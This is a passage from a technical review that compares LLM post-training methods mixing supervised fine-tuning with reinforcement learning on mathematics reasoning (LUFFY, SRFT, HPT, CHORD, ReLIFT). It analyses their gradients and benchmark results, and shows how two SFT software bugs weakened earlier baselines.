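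In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PEAR, a newer reweighting method, beat DFT and proximal SFT on mathematics and logic. It was also a better starting point for RL than plain SFT. After the same GRPO training, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 38.3% when it started from PEAR and 13.1% when it started from SFT.

In *Palmyra x6 Technical Report*, Du, Kamble and colleagues (2026) report that the company Writer used ASFT with λ = 0.1 to train a much larger model, with 744 billion parameters, to use software tools. They did twelve development runs with SFT and ASFT but published no scores comparing the two. Their penalty is narrower than the original because it compares the trained and reference models only on the demonstrated token at each position. Without its usual system message, the trained model scored 55.4 on a test of resistance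 to harmful requests, compared with 58.4 for the base model. The difference is small, but training was a single pass over a small dataset at a very low learning rate, largely on responses that the model had produced itself with hints. Each of these conditions would limit drift even without an anchor.

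## Experiments that train on demonstrations and rewards in one stage

Reweighted SFT trains the model only on a fixed set of demonstrations, never on its own attempts. GRPO does train on the model's attempts, but if every attempt at a prompt fails, every advantage is zero and the prompt produces no update. With groups of eight samples, every attempt fails about 66% of the time on a problem the model solves 5% of the time, and about 92% of the time on one it solves 1% of the time.

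Since 2025, several research groups have added demonstrations to GRPO so that a prompt still produces an update when every sampled answer fails. They work mostly on mathematics, where a program checks the final answer, and most of their demonstrations come from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. Four of these methods, LUFFY, SRFT, HPT and CHORD, leave out the usual KL penalty, so the demonstrations are their main anchor. The methods differ in when a demonstration affects the model and how strongly it affects each token.

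### LUFFY: a demonstration inside the GRPO group

Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, put a demonstration among the model's own samples. Their method, LUFFY, handles each prompt as follows:

1. The model samples seven responses.
2. The training program adds DeepSeek-R1's solution as an eighth response and scores all of them.
3. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward to get the advantages, without dividing by the standard deviation.
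4. It takes a gradient step that raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers that of the others.

Like PPO, GRPO multiplies each token's advantage by a probability ratio, also called an importance weight. For a demonstration, the denominator should be DeepSeek-R1's probability of the token. Yan and colleagues set it to 1, which lets them use existing datasets without running DeepSeek-R1 or matching the two models' tokens. The ratio is then the current policy's probability p, and the gradient with respect to the token's logit is the advantage times p(1 − p).

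This is the DFT gradient multiplied by an advantage, so it nearly ignores unlikely tokens, which may contain the reasoning that the model lacks. In the experiments, entropy fell much faster than under ordinary RL. Yan and colleagues therefore replace the ratio p with p/(p + 0.1), a step they call policy shaping. The gradient becomes

advantage × 0.1 × p(1 − p) / (p + 0.1)².

Shaping raises the gradient about eightfold, to 0.082, for a token with probability 0.01 and lowers it tenfold, to 0.009, for a token with probability 0.9. The shaped gradient is largest at a probability of about 0.08.

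The ablation on Qwen2.5-Math-7B shows how much depends on this change. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Training | Own samples only | With a demonstration in the group |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 45.5% | 44.4% |
| With shaping | 42.0% | 47.8% |
| Without clipping | 44.9% | not reported |
| With shaping, without clipping | not reported | 50.1% |

Adding a demonstration to the group without shaping gave a slightly lower score than RL alone. The gain came from combining the demonstration with shaping and the removal of PPO's clipping, neither of which helped without a demonstration. Yan and colleagues tried five values for the constant in the shaping function and found 0.1 best. Its reported average is the same 50.1% as in the main results, so they appear to have chosen it on the test problems. In a later reproduction, *Reuse your FLOPs* also chose 0.1 after trying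 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2.

Yan and colleagues also prove that LUFFY converges at a rate of 1/√K in the number of updates K, measured by the squared size of the gradient rather than the gap to the best reward. A small gradient is weak evidence of a good policy, since the reward gradient also vanishes when the model almost never succeeds. The bound contains the square root of the ratio between the largest and smallest importance weights, and it assumes that clipping limits both. In their experiments, Yan and colleagues don't clip the weights on demonstrations and set the denominator of those weights to 1, so a single token with probability 0.0001 could make the bound 100 times looser.

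### SRFT: a sum of losses with entropy-dependent weights

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRFT*, apply an SFT loss and an RL loss to every demonstration, whether or not the model can already solve the problem. Their loss is the sum of four terms:

- w_SFT × the SFT loss on the demonstration
- an RL loss on the demonstration, with the group advantage and a denominator of 1, as in LUFFY but without shaping
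- w_RL × the average of −log π over the model's correct samples
- the average of log π over its wrong samples, which training lowers.

The weights depend on the policy's entropy H:

w_SFT = 0.5 × exp(−H) and w_RL = 0.1 × exp(H).

Here w_SFT acts as λ, multiplying the imitation term. It falls when the policy is uncertain, which is meant to limit the disruption from demonstrations that differ greatly from the model's own responses. The small w_RL slows the loss of entropy that comes from reinforcing answers the model is already likely to give.

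Of the two losses on the demonstration, the SFT loss contributes more to the gradient for unlikely tokens, and the RL loss contributes more for likely ones. Suppose H is 0.3, so that w_SFT is 0.37, and the demonstration's advantage is 2.83. For a token with probability 0.01, the SFT loss contributes 0.37 to the gradient on its logit and the RL loss contributes 0.03. For a token with probability 0.9, the SFT loss contributes 0.04 and the RL loss 0.25.

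As training makes the policy more confident, H falls and w_SFT rises towards 0.5. The anchor therefore grows stronger late in training, whereas according to the theory of speed and bias it should weaken once the model succeeds. If the demonstrations are correct, the stronger anchor reduces reward only slightly, but it keeps training the model to write like DeepSeek-R1.

Fu and colleagues tested the weights by fixing each one at 1 in turn. Accuracy on five mathematics tests fell from 59.1% to 55.1% with w_SFT fixed and to 56.2% with w_RL fixed. These results don't show that the weights need to depend on entropy, because fixing a weight at 1 also made its term much larger. In the paper's plot, entropy stays between about 0 and 0.5, so w_SFT varies only between 0.30 and 0.50 and w_RL between 0.10 and 0.16. A constant w_SFT of 0.4 might have worked as well as the adaptive one.

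### HPT and ReLIFT: imitation only where the model fails

Lv and colleagues choose between the two losses separately for each prompt. Their method, Hybrid Post-Training (HPT), which some papers call UPT, samples eight responses and measures the share P that are correct:

- if P ≤ γ, it trains on the demonstration with SFT and ignores the samples
- if P > γ, it trains on the samples with GRPO and ignores the demonstration.

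With γ = 0, the setting for Qwen models, HPT uses SFT only when all eight samples fail. If the model's success rate on a prompt is s, this happens with probability (1 − s)⁸, which is 66% at s = 0.05, 6% at s = 0.3 and 0.4% at s = 0.5. The rule therefore acts as a separate λ schedule for each prompt, with imitation fading as the model learns to solve the problem. In LUFFY, the demonstration's average advantage also shrinks with success, but only in proportion to 1 − s, so at s = 0.5 it is still half its maximum.

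Raising γ makes imitation last much longer. A prompt with a success rate of 0.3 gets SFT 55% of the time with γ = 2/8, compared with 6% with γ = 0. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average accuracy was 41.9% for γ = 0, 38.7% for 1/8 and 39.0% for 2/8. But Lv and colleagues used 2/8 for Llama-3.1-8B, which is weaker at mathematics, so the best threshold probably depends on the model.

They also tested how to train on the demonstration when the model's samples fail to solve a prompt. A plain SFT step gave 41.9%, LUFFY's RL loss, which treats the demonstration as a sample, gave 38.1%, and a weighted sum of the two gave 40.3%.

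ReLIFT uses nearly the same rule but collects a batch of failed prompts before imitating their solutions. In *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately with SFT and RL and tracked accuracy on 1,000 questions grouped by difficulty. RL did better on questions the model could already solve in at least three of eight attempts. SFT did better on questions it had never solved, but made it fail some it had previously answered correctly. ReLIFT puts each question with no correct sample into a buffer, along with a verified solution from a stronger model. Once the buffer holds a full batch, ReLIFT takes one SFT step on it, with an added entropy bonus. The method needed about 8,000 demonstrations, compared with 46,000 for LUFFY.

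Another approach makes failed prompts easier instead of imitating whole solutions. *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces Prefix-RFT, which uses the opening of a demonstration to guide the model's own generation. Like UFT's hints, these prefixes can turn a group of failed attempts into one with some successes.

### CHORD: a scheduled weight and a token weight

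Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, study models that have already learned to follow instructions and therefore have a settled way of responding. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, accuracy first fell, then rose above its starting level, and finally slipped as the model overfitted. Their method, CHORD, limits this disruption by minimising

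(1 − μ) × GRPO loss + μ × SFT loss.

The weight μ multiplies the imitation term, so it corresponds to λ = μ/(1 − μ) in the hybrid objective. The demonstrations can cover different problems from those used for RL, and in the mathematics experiments the two sets did not overlap.

The first version, CHORD-μ, lowers μ from 0.9 to 0.05 and then holds it there. This corresponds to lowering λ from 9 to about 0.05. The decline takes 200 steps according to the main text but 30 according to the appendix. A fixed μ always did worse than the declining one. A fixed μ of 0.1 or 0.5 could do worse than RL alone, and one of 0.02 made little difference.

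Zhang and colleagues also tried an adaptive schedule that set μ to a threshold minus the average reward, or to zero once the average reward exceeded the threshold. This schedule still needs tuning, because on tool-use tasks a threshold of 0.5 gave 78.1%, slightly above the fixed schedule's 77.6%, but a threshold of 0.7 gave 75.6%.

The second version, CHORD-φ, keeps μ at 0.1 and multiplies each demonstrated token's loss by

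φ = p(1 − p).

This weight is highest for a token with probability 0.5 and close to zero for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1. The gradient on the token's logit is φ × (1 − p), which peaks at a probability of one third. The table compares the gradients for a demonstrated token under each loss, with an advantage of 1 and before any global weight is applied.

| Token probability | SFT | RL loss on a demonstration | LUFFY with shaping | CHORD-φ |
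|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.082 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.225 | 0.081 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.069 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

LUFFY and CHORD-φ both give little weight to tokens that the model already predicts confidently. LUFFY gives unlikely tokens more weight, while CHORD-φ gives them less, much as DFT does.

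Zhang and colleagues also tried other token weights in place of φ. Focal loss, which gives the most weight to unlikely tokens, reduced accuracy on the AMC mathematics competition to 34.4%, compared with 55.0% for RL alone and 59.7% for CHORD-φ. Training only on the 5% of tokens where the model's entropy was highest gave 58.8% on AMC and the best score on AIME 2024. Avoiding very unlikely tokens therefore seems more important than the exact form of φ.

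This appears to conflict with HPT, where the best way to use demonstrations was plain SFT, which also emphasises unlikely tokens. However, Lv and colleagues trained base and mathematics models and used SFT only on failed prompts, while Zhang and colleagues trained an instruction-following model and applied the SFT loss throughout. Neither group tested which of these differences matters.

### One prompt with no correct samples and with four

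The table shows a single update on one prompt, first when all the model's samples are wrong and then when four are correct. It assumes a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, except in SRFT, where a wrong answer gets −1. GRPO, SRFT, HPT and CHORD-φ use eight of the model's own samples. LUFFY uses seven and one demonstration. For SRFT, the demonstration joins the eight samples as a ninth response, and the entropy is 0.3.

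| Method | None correct | Four correct |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | No update | Correct samples +1, wrong samples −1 |
| LUFFY | Demonstration +0.875, each sample −0.125 | Demonstration and correct samples +0.375, wrong samples −0.625 |
| SRFT | SFT on the demonstration with weight 0.37, plus RL on it with advantage 2.83; lowers all eight samples | SFT on the demonstration with weight 0.37, plus RL on it with advantage 0.89; raises correct samples with weight 0.13 and lowers wrong ones with weight 1 |
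| HPT, γ = 0 | SFT on the demonstration | Same as GRPO |
| CHORD-φ | No update from this prompt; SFT on other prompts continues | 0.9 × the GRPO update, plus SFT on other prompts |

LUFFY, SRFT and HPT all learn from the failed group, but their updates differ in size. For a demonstrated token with probability 0.01, the gradient on its logit is 0.99 in HPT, about 0.39 in SRFT and 0.07 in LUFFY, before any averaging over tokens. SRFT also makes the wrong samples less likely even when all eight fail, but this doesn't indicate which other responses are correct.

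CHORD can help with this prompt only indirectly, through what the model learns from demonstrations of other problems. In practice, the prompt's group of eight failed answers might still provide some information, because the failures could earn different rewards. In the mathematics experiments, Zhang and colleagues gave −0.1 to a badly formatted wrong answer and −1 to an answer that ran past the length limit.

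When the model produces four correct samples, HPT stops using the demonstration. LUFFY gives the demonstration the same advantage as the model's own correct answers, and SRFT keeps training the model to imitate it with an unchanged SFT weight.

### The unified gradient estimator

Lv and colleagues also show that all these updates have the same algebraic form. They write the gradient as

stabilisation mask × (1 / reference probability) × advantage × gradient of π.

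The four parts have separate functions:

- The mask is 0 or 1 and switches off some updates, as PPO's clipping does.
- The reference probability determines how much weight a token gets.
- The advantage measures how good the response is.
- The gradient of π translates a change in probability into a change in the model's parameters.

SFT uses the current policy as the reference and sets the advantage to 1. GRPO uses the policy that generated the samples as the reference, along with the group advantage. LUFFY and SRFT set the reference to 1 for their RL loss on demonstrations. LUFFY also multiplies by the slope of its shaping function. The reference here is different from the fixed reference model in a KL anchor.

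If a response has probability π = 0.2, the gradient of π with respect to the response's logit is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. SFT divides this by 0.2, which gives 0.8. LUFFY without shaping divides it by 1 and multiplies by the advantage, which gives 0.16 times the advantage. GRPO's gradient is 0.8 times the advantage, but GRPO samples the response only one time in five.

The derivation starts from the gradient of the hybrid objective, which has one average over the policy's samples and another, multiplied by μ, over the demonstrations. Rewriting both as averages over a single reference distribution gives a combined advantage of

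r(y) + μ × data(y)/π(y).

If the response above is the only demonstration and earns a reward of 1, and μ is 0.5, the combined advantage is 1 + 0.5/0.2 = 3.5. Multiplying this by 0.16 gives 0.56, which equals the reward gradient of 0.16 plus half the SFT gradient of 0.8.

The unification shows that reward and imitation gradients can be added in one update, and it shows where existing methods differ. LUFFY, for example, differs from SFT mainly in the reference probability. The unification does not establish that all the methods optimise the same objective. Setting the reference to 1 changes the average gradient, so the RL loss on demonstrations is a biased estimate of each part of the hybrid objective. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that this choice introduces much bias.

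The formula is also very general, because any loss that depends on the policy's probabilities has a gradient that is a weighted sum of gradients of π, and the first three parts can supply almost any weights. Fitting a method into the formula is therefore no evidence that the method works. The formula also doesn't imply HPT's rule of imitating only after failure, which Lv and colleagues chose for its simplicity and tested by experiment.

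### Final scores

Three of the papers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on the same five sets of mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy on those five. The averages for the LUFFY and HPT papers leave out AIME 2025, which the SRFT paper did not use.

| Training | LUFFY paper | SRFT paper | HPT paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 48.4% | 54.3% | 48.8% |
| RL alone | 51.5% | 49.3% | 48.9% |
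| SFT, then RL | 53.2% | 54.5% | 51.5% |
| LUFFY | 55.5% | 55.5% | 55.3% |
| SRFT | not tested | 59.5% | 49.9% |
| HPT | not tested | not tested | 58.9% |

Each paper reports that its own method performs best, but other researchers have since disputed the SFT baselines used to claim an advantage over SFT followed by RL.

SRFT's headline result is 59.1%, 9.0 points above RL alone. The main results table gives 59.5% because its AMC score is about two points higher than the ablation's. The 9.0-point margin is over Oat-Zero, which another group trained with RL on different data. The margin is 9.8 points over the GRPO model that Fu and colleagues trained on SRFT's own dataset, and about 5 points over SFT followed by RL.

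Baseline scores differ by as much as some of these gains. Fu and colleagues report 47.3% for SFT in one table and 54.3% in another, and their two figures for the untrained model are 34.0% and 23.5%. Lv and colleagues implemented SRFT themselves because the official code was not public, and their version scored 49.9%, almost 10 points below the original result. Their version may contain errors, but SRFT's lead is uncertain without a successful reproduction.

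LUFFY's reported gain also depends on the comparison. Yan and colleagues emphasise a 6.4-point lead on six tests over earlier RL models, which other groups had trained on different data. The lead was 4.6 points over RL in their own setup and 1.9 points over SFT followed by RL. They report that LUFFY is significantly better than all the baselines, but their significance test resamples the scores and not the training runs, so it doesn't account for variation between runs.

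LUFFY and HPT also beat RL alone on weaker models. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, LUFFY reached 38.0% on the six tests, compared with 31.9% for SFT and 30.0% for RL. Lv and colleagues instead found that LUFFY scored below SFT on the same model, with 34.7% for LUFFY, 36.9% for SFT and 41.9% for HPT. On Llama-3.1-8B, RL reached 9.6%, LUFFY 13.2% and HPT 18.2%. These scores show a benefit from combining demonstrations and rewards, but they don't show whether combining them in one stage is better than using SFT followed by RL, because neither paper gives benchmark scores for that sequence on these two models.

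Ma and colleagues report that ReLIFT scored 52.6% on five mathematics tests and one general test, higher than SFT, RL, SFT followed by RL, and LUFFY. Fu and colleagues report that ReLIFT scored 54.0% on their five tests, slightly lower than SFT followed by RL.

The CHORD experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics, using 5,000 demonstrations and 20,000 RL problems, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on tool use. MMLU-Pro tests reasoning across academic subjects.

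| Training | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.8% | 11.7% | 6.7% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| RL alone | 52.1% | 13.2% | 8.5% | 45.8% | 77.1% |
| Best SFT, then RL | 58.4% | 17.1% | 16.3% | 51.3% | 76.1% |
| LUFFY | 52.8% | 16.6% | 14.3% | 44.0% | 76.1% |
| CHORD-μ | 60.8% | 18.1% | 17.9% | 43.3% | 77.6% |
| CHORD-φ | 62.5% | 18.2% | 17.2% | 56.2% | 78.5% |

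CHORD-φ has the best score on four of the five tests, but its lead over SFT followed by RL is about one point on each AIME test. Each of those tests has 30 problems, so solving one more problem adds 3.3 points. CHORD-μ's schedule led to better mathematics scores than SFT followed by RL, but its score was eight points lower on MMLU-Pro, which also covers other subjects.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered less than their similarity to the model's own responses. On tool use, Zhang and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-R1's demonstrations with ones from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a weaker model whose style was closer to that of the model being trained. SFT followed by RL improved from 76.1% to 77.7% and CHORD-μ from 77.6% to 78.1%, while CHORD-φ barely changed, at 78.3%. With the new demonstrations, SFT followed by RL came within a point of both versions of CHORD.

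On three general reasoning tests outside mathematics, Yan and colleagues report 57.8% for LUFFY, 57.3% for RL alone and 44.8% for SFT followed by RL. LUFFY avoided most of the damage that SFT caused, but it hardly improved on RL at equal numbers of updates. SRFT reportedly leads RL-only models by 10.9 points on the same tests, but it would lead the RL model that Yan and colleagues trained by about 5 points.

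### Speed and computing cost

Adding demonstrations often makes reward rise faster, but a fast start does not always lead to a better final score. Fu and colleagues show that SRFT's training reward rises faster than with RL alone. LUFFY without shaping improved much faster than RL at first, then levelled off, and RL caught up. With shaping, LUFFY's accuracy continued to rise.

Some runs start more slowly because the model first has to adapt to the demonstrations. The training reward of LUFFY and CHORD-μ fell before it rose. In CHORD's runs with μ fixed at 0.1, an instruction-following model's reward also dropped at first, but a base model's reward rose steadily. Demonstrations may therefore speed up training less for models that already have a settled style.

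Demonstrations speed up training most clearly when RL alone makes no progress. Yan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on problems that DeepSeek-R1 could solve within 4,000 tokens. The reward fell to zero under RL alone but rose steadily under LUFFY. RL alone also worked on an easier set, where DeepSeek-R1's solutions took fewer than 2,000 tokens. These results support the theory that demonstrations help most when success is rare. A short SFT phase before RL might also have worked on the harder set, but the experiment did not include one.

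Comparisons with sequential training are less consistent. Fu and colleagues found in a preliminary test that adding the SFT and RL losses with equal weight was more efficient than running SFT first. Yan and colleagues found that adding the two losses gave lower final accuracy than sequential training. It reached 40.1% on the six tests, which was also below SFT and RL alone. It was also the slowest method, at 133 hours on eight GPUs, because the model learned to write very long responses, which took longer to sample.

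Estimates of training time disagree even on which method is faster. Yan and colleagues report 77 hours for LUFFY and 130 for SFT followed by RL, both on eight GPUs. Ma and colleagues report 73 hours for LUFFY, 57 for SFT followed by RL and 52 for ReLIFT. Much of the difference probably comes from the length of the RL phase, which lasted 500 updates in the first comparison and 300 in the second. RL alone took less time than any of them, at 40 hours. These figures do not include the computing time needed to generate the demonstrations with a much larger model.

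HPT does not need a separate SFT phase before RL. Lv and colleagues compared HPT with SFT followed by GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, measuring accuracy on 255 training problems over 50 passes through them. SFT followed by GRPO was more accurate at first because the model had already learned from SFT, but HPT later overtook it, especially on the hardest problems.

### Entropy, response length and stability

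In the LUFFY experiments, the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell almost to zero after about 200 updates with RL alone. The model then produced nearly the same response every time to a given prompt, so further sampling gave it little new information. LUFFY, SRFT and HPT all kept entropy higher, which is consistent with continued exploration. However, higher entropy is not a benefit in itself, since random rewards can also raise it while making a model worse.

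The effect on entropy depends largely on how the loss weights demonstrated tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that an unweighted SFT loss made entropy rise sharply as the demonstrations disrupted the model's usual responses. Weighting each token by its probability instead made entropy fall below that of RL alone. Yan and colleagues saw the same fall with LUFFY before they added shaping. CHORD-φ avoided both extremes, and its reward rose without the initial drop seen with CHORD-μ.

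The most direct test of exploration is whether a model can find a correct answer given many attempts. Lv and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem on three competition tests. Models trained with HPT solved the most problems overall, and the methods that included SFT did better than GRPO alone. Demonstrations seem to have added solutions that the model would rarely have found by sampling on its own.

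Response length shows how closely a model copies its demonstrations. In the CHORD experiments, the demonstrations were DeepSeek-R1's mathematics solutions, which averaged 6,132 tokens, while the original model's solutions averaged 659. After training, the model averaged 1,423 tokens with RL alone, 2,444 with CHORD-φ, 4,830 with the best SFT followed by RL, and 6,081 with CHORD-μ. CHORD-φ and CHORD-μ reached similar accuracy on the AIME tests, so the model could benefit from the demonstrations without matching their length.

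The LUFFY experiments show a similar difference, with responses averaging 2,832 tokens under LUFFY and 4,646 under SFT. SFT's wrong answers were often especially long. When Yan and colleagues added a plain SFT loss to RL, responses quickly grew longer and eventually passed the demonstrations' length. Under HPT, length rose early and stayed high after most updates had switched to RL, but it remained below the demonstrations' limit of about 8,000 tokens. Lv and colleagues take this sustained length as evidence that the model had learned a longer way of reasoning, although it could also reflect a copied style rather than useful reasoning.

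Small models can be less stable when they learn from very different demonstrations. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, SFT lowered AMC accuracy from 33.1% to 22.5%. Subsequent RL raised it to 36.2%, but RL without SFT reached 39.1% and CHORD-φ reached 41.9%. Zhang and colleagues note that more and better demonstrations might change this ranking.

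## Comparisons of mixed training with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning

The papers on LUFFY, SRFT and HPT each reported that their method beat SFT followed by RL, by two to seven points on the same five mathematics tests. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found that the SFT baselines in such comparisons were too weak, mainly because of two software bugs. With the bugs fixed, SFT followed by RL averages 62.5% on those five tests. The three earlier papers had reported between 51.5% and 54.5% for it, and the best score for a mixed method was 59.5%.

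### Two bugs that weakened SFT

A batch of training examples often does not fit in a GPU's memory, so the training program splits it into micro-batches, computes a gradient for each, and takes one step with their sum. DeepSpeed, a widely used library for training large models, can save more memory by running the optimiser on the CPU. A change to DeepSpeed in September 2024 introduced a bug in this mode that let only the first micro-batch's gradient reach the optimiser. With eight micro-batches per step, seven-eighths of the examples would have had no effect on the model. The bug is hard to notice because the run does not crash.

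The other bug was in how several programs averaged the SFT loss. They averaged it within each mini-batch and then averaged those averages, instead of giving every response token the same weight. Suppose one mini-batch has 1,000 response tokens with an average loss of 1.0, and another has 9,000 with an average loss of 0.5. The correct average is 0.55, but the faulty method gives 0.75 because each token in the smaller mini-batch counts nine times as much as each token in the larger one. SFT programs inherited this method from pretraining, where it is harmless because every mini-batch holds the same number of tokens.

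Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs separately in OpenRLHF, the program that produced LUFFY's SFT baseline. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B three times with each version and averaged accuracy over five mathematics tests and MMLU-Pro.

| Version of SFT | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both bugs present | 48.3% |
| Loss fixed | 49.1% |
| Optimiser fixed | 53.4% |
| Both fixed | 54.0% |
| verl, a separate program | 53.8% |

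The optimiser bug caused most of the shortfall. The loss bug accounted for less than a point, which is close to the spread between runs. The match with verl, whose SFT code is independent, is good evidence that the fixes are correct.

The optimiser bug lowered the scores of the SFT baselines but not those of the mixed methods, which ran in verl and so did not use DeepSpeed. Prefix-RFT took its baselines from the LUFFY paper. The evidence is less direct for ReLIFT and HPT. ReLIFT ran SFT with an affected program, but its configuration is unpublished, and the HPT paper does not describe its SFT settings.

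SRFT's baseline was weak for another reason. Fu and colleagues ran SFT with a learning rate ten times lower than LUFFY's and a batch twice as large. When Limozin and colleagues copied those settings, SFT averaged 48.3%, compared with 53.8% under LUFFY's settings. The stronger baseline reduces SRFT's lead over SFT on these six tests from 7.6 points to 2.1.

### The corrected results

In the main comparison, sequential training used the same 46,000 problems as the mixed methods, with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. It consisted of three passes of SFT followed by 500 GRPO updates without a KL penalty. The table gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on six mathematics tests and, separately, on three science and general-knowledge tests. For Llama-3.1-8B, it gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

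| Training | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, other tests | Llama, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2% | 52.4% | 33.9% |
| SFT, then RL | 57.0% | 59.9% | 43.7% |
| SFT, then 50 RL updates | 55.6% | 59.2% | not tested |
| LUFFY, re-run | 46.3% | 58.0% | 14.4% |
| ReLIFT, re-run | 48.8% | 56.2% | 15.6% |
| Prefix-RFT, published | 51.8% | 58.4% | 17.0% |
| HPT, published | 52.7% | 59.0% | 21.5% |
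| SRFT, published | 53.2% | 62.5% | 16.2% |

On mathematics, SFT followed by RL beats the best mixed method by 3.8 points on Qwen and 22.2 points on Llama. Corrected SFT alone beats every mixed method on Llama, but on Qwen it scores slightly below HPT and SRFT.

The comparison is not fully controlled. Limozin and colleagues re-ran only LUFFY and ReLIFT, once each, and took the other scores from the original papers. Their LUFFY run scored 3.8 points below the published 50.1%, so the re-runs may understate these methods. SFT followed by RL still scored 6.9 points above the published figure, with a standard deviation of 0.3 across three runs. The published SRFT score may be too high, since Lv and colleagues' implementation scored almost 10 points lower. The published Llama scores also come from a simpler prompt, which the earlier papers used because the model could not follow the full one. After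 corrected SFT, the model followed the full prompt without difficulty.

SRFT also outperformed SFT followed by RL outside mathematics, scoring 62.5% against 59.9%. Most of that gap comes from GPQA-Diamond, where SRFT scored 46.4% and SFT followed by RL scored 40.6%. SFT alone scored 24.6% there, about what guessing would achieve on four-option questions, so the RL phase had to recover a lot of accuracy.

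The training curves suggest why SFT followed by RL did better on mathematics. After SFT, the RL phase began with a training reward above 80% on Qwen and about 60% on Llama. LUFFY and ReLIFT never reached those starting levels, and on Llama neither passed 30% in 500 updates. This fits the theory of sparse reward, in which SFT alone makes initially rare correct responses likely much sooner than a mixed objective does. A separate SFT phase gives imitation full weight while the reward is still uninformative.

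The full sequence also used the most compute. Limozin and colleagues estimate 66.5 exaFLOPs (1 exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations) for LUFFY and 87.6 for ReLIFT. The same method gives about 145 for SFT followed by 500 RL updates. The shorter run, with 50 updates at five times the learning rate, is therefore the fairer test of efficiency. It used 36.3 exaFLOPs, including 24.3 for SFT, and still beat SRFT on mathematics by 2.4 points.

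### Ceilings and plasticity

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-Training*, had already ranked the sequence above mixed training, using far more demonstrations. They fitted the S-shaped curve described earlier, whose upper limit is the ceiling, to the accuracy of each run. Plasticity is the ceiling minus the accuracy at the start of the phase, so for the sequence

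final ceiling = accuracy after SFT + plasticity of the RL phase.

RL on Qwen2.5-7B without prior SFT started at 46.1% and had a fitted ceiling of 71.3%. The gap between the two, called plasticity, was 25.2 points. After long SFT on 889,000 demonstrations, RL started at 76.3% and had a fitted ceiling of 85.7%. Long SFT therefore reduced plasticity to 9.4 points but raised the ceiling by 14.4 points.

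#### The direct comparison

Ding and colleagues compared the approaches on 2,157 problems from six mathematics test sets, after removing problems that closely resembled the training data. The table gives the highest level each approach reached.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| RL alone | 74.3% | 2.2% |
| Best mixed method | 72.7% (LUFFY) | 12.2% (HPT) |
| SFT alone | 76.9% | 67.1% |
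| SFT, then RL | 78.1% | 68.7% |

On Qwen2.5-7B, LUFFY and the RL methods reached about 71.5% within 25 exaFLOPs and then gained almost nothing more. SFT was at 69.8% at that point but continued to improve for hundreds of exaFLOPs. A comparison that stopped at 25 exaFLOPs would have ranked SFT last, but it would not have favoured mixing over plain RL, since the two were about level.

SRFT was unstable, fluctuating 2.6 times as much as the RL baseline. Ding and colleagues also applied the mixed methods to a finished SFT model, which Limozin and colleagues leave open as a possible use for mixing. RL alone did best from that starting point, and SRFT again failed to converge stably.

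SFT used up to 889,000 demonstrations for up to eight passes, while the RL and mixed runs used about 37,000 problems and usually levelled off or became unstable within one pass. But the number of demonstrations cannot fully explain the results. SFT on only 1,000 selected solutions reached 73.8%, higher than LUFFY's best level, using 2.3 exaFLOPs, a small fraction of LUFFY's compute. Those solutions were unusually long, averaging almost 10,000 tokens, so the kind of demonstration may matter as much as the number.

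The mixed methods HPT and LUFFY gained accuracy with little compute on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose pretraining emphasised mathematics. On the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, however, HPT levelled off below both RL baselines. On Llama-3.2-3B, the mixed methods did much better than RL alone, which made no progress within its limit of 200 updates.

#### How far to trust the fitted ceilings

For each SFT dataset, Ding and colleagues started RL from several checkpoints. The table gives the checkpoint with the highest fitted ceiling.

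| SFT demonstrations | After SFT | RL plasticity | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 25.2 | 71.3 |
| 1,000 | 73.8 | 3.7 | 77.5 |
| 102,000, easy | 73.5 | 4.6 | 78.1 |
| 102,000, all difficulties | 74.8 | 3.6 | 78.3 |
| 102,000, hard | 75.4 | 9.8 | 85.2 |
| 889,000 | 76.3 | 9.4 | 85.7 |

These ceilings are extrapolations, and some are fragile. The other four checkpoints trained on hard demonstrations had ceilings between 77.6 and 80.6, so the ceiling of 85.2 looks like an outlier. The ceilings also come from an improved RL method and a larger set of RL problems, so the fair comparison with LUFFY's 72.7 is the measured 78.1, not the extrapolated 85.7.

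Ding and colleagues advise running SFT until the loss on held-out demonstrations is within 2% of its minimum, and stopping before it rises by 10%. In support, they note that switching to RL after 69.8 exaFLOPs of SFT gave a ceiling of 81.1, compared with 85.7 after 1,048. However, their fits also give a ceiling of 84.8 after only 34.9 exaFLOPs. The results are therefore stronger evidence for doing SFT before RL than for doing a lot of it.

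### Choosing the SFT model

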